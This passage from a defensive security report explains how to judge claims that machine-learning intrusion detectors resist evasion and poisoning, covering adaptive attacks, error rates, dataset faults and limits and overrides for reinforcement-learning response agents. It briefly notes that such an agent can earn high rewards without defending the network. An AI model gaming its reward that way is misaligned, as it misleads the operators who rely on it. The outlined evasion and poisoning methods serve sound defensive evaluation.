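| CIC-IDS-2017 | PPO | 96.3% → 69.4% | 96.1% → 75.9% |
| ACI-IoT | SAC | 97.6% → 68.5% | 86.1% → 68.0% |
| ACI-IoT | DDPG | 94.6% → 69.7% | 79.6% → 66.2% |
| ACI-IoT | PPO | 93.5% → 69.5% | 85.9% → 68.4% |

On CIC-IDS-2017, the updates raised accuracy under a renewed attack by 6 to 14 points, but on ACI-IoT they made the classifier worse both with and without an attack. Quick recovery from one evasion attack is therefore poor evidence that a detector will resist another.

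Among the update methods, requesting labels for uncertain packets earned the highest average reward, closely followed by random sampling. Using the classifier's own labels did worst by far. Rivas and colleagues recommend small random samples for organisations with little time, because an overconfident classifier may flag too few packets as uncertain.

Fast retraining gives an attacker a new way to interfere with the detector. If an update uses 25 samples, an attacker who supplies five of them controls 20% of the new data. An attacker can also send harmless packets that are hard to classify, so that analysts spend their time labelling those instead of the real attack. Rivas and colleagues did not test poisoned updates. This defence needs the caps, outside labels and old model versions that protect other detectors from poisoning.

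### Matching the defence to the attacker

The choice of defence depends on the attacker. The accounting firm's intruder gets no feedback, so probe detection would achieve little. The firm should start with a daily upload limit for each machine, which needs no machine learning and directly limits how much data the intruder can send out. If it can collect enough examples of attacks, it could then train a classifier on delayed and padded versions of them.

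| What the attacker does | Defence to try first | Evidence | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises traffic without feedback | Totals tied to the attacker's goal, then adversarial training on realistic changes | Mostly reasoning for totals; experiments on feature rows for training | Late alerts; longer training | Small thefts; changes unlike the training examples |
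| Probes the live detector | Probe detection, with as little visible feedback as possible | One framework, five attacks | False alarms on repetitive software | Many addresses, or probes mixed with other traffic |
| Experiments on a private copy | Adversarial training and voting, using local data and models the copy lacks | Moderate gains against black-box attacks | More computing and perhaps more false alarms | Changes that transfer between models |
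| Makes small changes with full knowledge of the model | Certified smoothing | Proof within the radius | Hundreds of classifications per flow; lower accuracy | Any change beyond the radius |
| Adds packets or makes long delays | Certificates for traffic changes, with features that are costly to fake | Early research | Still unclear for certificates | Additions beyond the certified number |
| Attacks a product that the defender can't retrain | Purification | Feature-row attacks on the classifier alone | Slow; six points of clean accuracy in one test | Changes designed to survive the purifier |
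| Feeds false observations to a response agent | Policy training over all plausible false readings | Games and simulated robots | Longer training | Readings outside the permitted set |
| Changes disguise every few weeks | Retraining on small samples labelled by people | Gains on one dataset, losses on another | Analysts' time | The next disguise, or poisoned updates |

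## Judging a claim that a detector is robust

People who buy or review a detector usually get a report with a few headline numbers. Seven checks help them judge how far to trust those numbers: the threat model, the validity of the changed inputs, how well the attack fits the defence, the error rates, the poisoning budget, the number of training runs, and how much of the pipeline the test covered. The order matters because failing an early check makes the later numbers hard to interpret.

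Errors are common even in papers from leading security conferences. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 such papers for ten kinds of error and found at least three of these in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the model benefited from information it would not have in practice, such as statistics computed on the test data. More than half had an inadequate threat model.

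### What the test let the attacker do

A report fails the threat-model check if it calls a detector "robust to adversarial attacks" without stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible changes. It also falls short if it gives the perturbation budget only in scaled units, because a reader can't compare those with what a compromised laptop can do. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) gives both the threat model and the budget in unscaled terms. The attacker could change 42 of 82 flow features, and the budget of 0.2 let a typical feature nearly double.

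At that budget and a false-positive rate of 1%, Zaro's four detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the altered attacks. Zaro then retrained them with one family of attacks left out and tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76% for a random forest, 40% for XGBoost, and 26% and 23% for two neural networks. Zaro had originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for unknown ones, but these results show that this doesn't work. A vendor's tests on disguised versions of known attacks are therefore no evidence of how well its detector catches new kinds of attack.

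The next check is whether the changed inputs could be real traffic. A report should count the changed rows that break the domain constraints, but many reports only mention that values stayed within range. Suppose an attack evades the detector with 900 of 1,000 flows, but 600 of those flows, once changed, break the constraints. The remaining 300 are valid evasions, so the FNR is at least 30%. It could be higher, because the attacker might find valid changes that let some of the other 600 evade the detector.

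### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose a detector raises an alert if either its classifier or an extra check for altered flows gives a score above 0.5. One possible change to a malicious flow lowers the classifier's score to 0.10 but raises the check's score to 0.80. Another change brings both scores to 0.45. An attack written for the classifier alone chooses 0.10 and 0.80, the check catches the flow, and the tester records a success for the defence. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, instead minimises

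max( f(x + δ), g(x + δ) )

where f is the classifier's score and g is the check's. It finds the change that scores 0.45 on both and evades the detector.

One image-classifier defence that failed in much this way resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, so a change an attacker computed for one random version often didn't work on the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions to look for a change that worked on all of them, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Merzouk's purifier also adds random noise, so it needs the same kind of test.

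A report fails this check if the tester computed the attacks on the undefended model and then ran the altered flows through the defence. Trying only a few adaptive attacks is a milder weakness. *AMDS* (2026) presents a detector that combines disagreement between models, uncertainty and an anomaly signal. It reports 94.4% accuracy under adaptive white-box attack, but acknowledges that only two attack variants were tested. A reader should find out whether either was designed to keep all three signals low at once.

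Zaro's test of tree-based detectors is more convincing. A tree's score changes only when a feature crosses a split point, so a search that tries only the two ends of each feature's range can miss values in between that evade detection. Zaro also tried values on both sides of the split points, then ran an exact optimisation over all the permitted changes. Neither method found many more evasions, so the trees are probably robust to the permitted changes.

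A vendor that does not want to publish the details an adaptive attack requires can still give them to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and rare events

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million flows are malicious, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms. The table shows how this detector performs before and after disguised traffic raises its FNR from 1% to 90%, and compares it with a detector that never raises an alert.

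| | FNR 1% | FNR 90% | No alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 99 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9% | 1% | None |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.89% | 99.99% |

The attack hides 89 more malicious flows but lowers accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, and the useless detector has the highest accuracy of the three.

Precision depends on the mix of traffic. On a test set with 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious flows, the detector with an FNR of 1% would find 990 attacks and raise one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9%. On the million flows, its precision is 9%, and it would need an FPR of about 0.01% to raise only one false alarm per attack found.

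A report should give the false negative rate and false positive rate (FPR) before and after the attack, at the same threshold, along with the expected number of alerts per day. The tester should set the threshold on data separate from the test set and, if possible, collected earlier. When Zaro set thresholds for an FPR of 1% on earlier traffic, the FPR on later traffic was 1.4% to 1.6%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

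### The poisoning budget

A claim such as "withstands 1% poisoning" is incomplete unless it also states how much data the detector learns from, how many times it is refitted and how many machines the attacker controls. If a detector learns from a million flows a day, 1% is 10,000 flows, and one laptop can supply them by opening a connection about every nine seconds. If it learns from 5,000 flows labelled by analysts, 1% is 50 wrong labels, which would be much harder for an outsider to arrange.

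Poisoning that affects a small share of the training data can still affect a large share of one kind of traffic, as with the flipped rewards on slow uploads, so the report should give the false-negative rate (FNR) on the attack that the poisoning was meant to hide. A claim of robustness fails most clearly when the product learns from live traffic and comes with no poisoning test.

### Repeated training runs

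Two detectors trained with the same settings can differ greatly. *SoK* found that 44 of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security did too little to measure this variation, and 38 of those didn't address it at all. It recommends at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Suppose five training runs of a detector have false-negative rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 38% under attack. The average is 12%, which isn't typical of any of them. A customer installs only one trained model, so the vendor should report all five results and identify the run that became the product. If the vendor chose the best run by looking at the test results, it needs new test data to measure that model fairly.

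### From packets to alerts

A test of the whole pipeline starts with packets and ends with the alerts an analyst would see. Many published tests start from a file of precomputed features, so they can't reveal errors in the software that computed those features. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) notes that different tools can compute different values for the same feature from the same traffic. A model trained on one tool's output may therefore make more errors when a company's sensor uses a different tool.

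Such errors can affect a large part of a dataset. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined how CICFlowMeter built the flows in CICIDS2017. CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow when one side announced that it had finished sending, although a connection normally stays open until both sides have done so. The leftover packets became separate flows with the original label, and these fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

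Some connections that carried no attack data were also labelled as attacks, because the labels were based on addresses and time windows. After the team's corrections, flows labelled as web password guessing fell from 1,507 to 151, and botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738.

A random forest's overall accuracy was 0.99 on both the original and the corrected data, which helps to explain why the errors went unnoticed. But its F1 score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99 with the corrections. The model trained on the original data recognised botnets by the reset packets that mark failed connections. An evasion test on such a model partly measures how easily an attacker can remove a quirk of the dataset.

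CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used the same tool, and Engelen and colleagues also found flow errors in it. Liu, Engelen and colleagues then studied both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps among other reported faults, and describes corrected releases of both datasets. A report should name the release it used.

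Even a corrected dataset still needs careful use. Zaro removed 384,774 duplicate or contradictory rows from the roughly 2.1 million in the improved CICIDS2017. Only 104 web attacks remained, with 32 in each test set, so one flow changes the web-attack detection rate by about three percentage points.

NSL-KDD is also outdated. Its records come from a 1999 dataset, made before cloud services existed and before most websites encrypted their traffic. Researchers can still use it to compare methods under equal conditions, but an FNR measured on it is a poor estimate of the FNR on a network in 2026.

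A simple baseline can show that a dataset is too easy. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, which uses 115 features and several autoencoders, with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. On recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88% of malicious packets and the rule caught over 99%. The attack sent packets so fast that the packet rate was enough to detect it. For an RL detector, the obvious baseline is an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels.

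### Comparing detectors on shared benchmarks

Detectors for provenance graphs are hard to compare because researchers prepare, split and label the data differently. *PIDSMaker* puts eight of them into one framework with the same preparation and labels. Labelling can change a result greatly. Suppose an attack involves 10 nodes with 200 ordinary neighbours, and a detector flags one of the malicious nodes and 150 of the neighbours. If only the 10 nodes count as malicious, its FNR is 90% and its precision is below 1%. If the whole neighbourhood counts, its FNR is 28% and its precision is 100%.

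The framework labels individual nodes. It can repeat each experiment, five times by default, and report the spread of the results. Its creators warn that some detectors set their thresholds with methods that assume an attack is present, which a defender can't know in advance. The framework doesn't yet test adversarial robustness, though its creators plan to add this, so it supports fair comparisons only of ordinary detection.

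Response agents depend on a simulator, which can have faults. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues audited CAGE Challenge 4 using its two reference defenders, KEEP (King's graph-based defender) and H-MARL. If an agent receives an order while it is still carrying out the previous one, the simulator discards the new order without an error message, but still deducts one point if the order was to restore a machine. Penalties for restoring machines made up 41% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders, but the benchmark's reward tables don't list them.

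The evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defender's choices, so KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two leaderboard entries are only 4.65 points apart, and their order could be due to chance if their scores vary as much as KEEP's. Scores also vary with the training seed. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and retrained it with three seeds, which gave average scores of −190, −219 and −317. The released version scored −191.

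They also checked five published tables that compare defenders or attackers on this benchmark. None fully specified the model, the sampling and spread, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a higher score means a better defender.

Small assumptions in a simulator can matter as much as the choice of defender. On MiniCAGE, a version of the older CAGE Challenge 2, *SoK* trained defenders that always moved before the attacker. They averaged −17.2 in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained against B-Line fell from −19.0 to −104.1 when they faced Meander instead, a much larger drop than the rough comparison with King's defenders suggested.

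### Checking a product claim

In this invented example, a vendor advertises a detector that is "99.9% accurate, keeps 98.1% accuracy under adversarial attack and never stops learning from your network". The vendor tested one model on 100,000 rows from CICIDS2017, 2,000 of them malicious. It altered the malicious rows with FGSM, then ran them through the product's input-cleaning step.

The accuracy figures give a range for the FNR under attack. Accuracy was 99.9% on clean data, which means 100 errors, and 98.1% under attack, which means 1,900. There were therefore at most 100 false alarms on clean data, and that number stayed the same under attack because the attack didn't change the benign rows. The detector must have missed between 1,800 and 1,900 of the 2,000 attacks, an FNR of 90% to 95%.

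| Check | What the vendor did | What the buyer should request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Named FGSM but no attacker | Goal, knowledge, feedback and possible changes |
| Valid inputs | Edited all features freely | Recomputed features and a count of impossible rows |
| Adaptive attack | Computed changes without the cleaning step | An attack on the cleaning step and classifier together |
| Error rates | Gave accuracy only | FNR and FPR before and after, at one threshold |
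| Poisoning budget | Ran no test, although the product keeps learning | Tests over several refits, with the attacker's share of traffic |
| Repeated runs | Trained one model | At least five runs, with the product's run identified |
| Whole pipeline | Used ready-made rows from an old release | Packets replayed through the product's own sensor |

The vendor has no evidence that the detector is robust, and its own figures suggest the opposite. The detector may still be useful against ordinary attacks. The accounting firm could run it for a month without automatic blocking while a tester tries to copy 20 GB of dummy files from one laptop unnoticed, under the rules of the firm's threat model. If the tester succeeds, the firm has found a real weakness, but a detection would show only that the detector caught one attempt by one person.

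### Putting the detector into use

A company should keep some controls outside the learned part, so that an attacker who fools the model still faces other defences. For the accounting firm, these include signatures for known attacks, the daily upload limit for each machine and backups that the office computers can't change. A response agent also needs fixed limits, such as a list of servers it may never isolate, a maximum number of isolations per hour, and a rule that each isolation ends automatically unless a person extends it. Rice and colleagues know of no production system that uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning, so companies have little operating experience to justify looser limits.

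The override for a response agent should bypass the agent. In the CAGE 4 audit, a scripted supervisor, which did not check whether the agents were busy, ordered them to restore compromised machines. Under a harsh simulated attacker, only 61% of these orders took effect with KEEP and 36% with H-MARL. An administrator who wants to reconnect a server should be able to do so at the firewall and see confirmation that it worked.

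The logs have to let someone reconstruct a decision later. For every alert and a random sample of other flows, the company should keep the feature row, the score, the threshold and the versions of the feature software, scaling ranges and model. It should also keep packet captures and record where each training row came from. For a response agent, the log should record observations, rewards, the actions it ordered and the actions that took place. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) recommends also measuring which hosts attackers reach and how often, because an agent can earn high rewards without defending the network well. The company should store the logs on a separate machine, where a compromised host can't alter them.

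A small company should freeze learning by default and update the detector only after somebody has checked the new data. A larger company that updates automatically should stop updating when it finds a compromised host, when false alarms on checked benign flows exceed a set limit, or when the feature software changes. A few days without updates usually do little harm, so the company can freeze learning on suspicion alone.

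Rolling back to an older version needs stronger evidence, because it also discards legitimate learning. Suppose the company keeps 200 known attacks for testing, and five refits on trusted data missed between three and six of them. A new version that misses 14 is well outside that range, so the company should restore an older one. If poisoning is the likely cause, the restored version has to predate the suspected compromise, and the company has to remove the suspect rows from the stored data before the next refit.

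If a detector misses an attack, the company should run the recorded traffic through the old version before rolling back to it. If the old version also misses the attack, rolling back won't help, and the company needs a fixed rule or a lower threshold while it works on a better detector.
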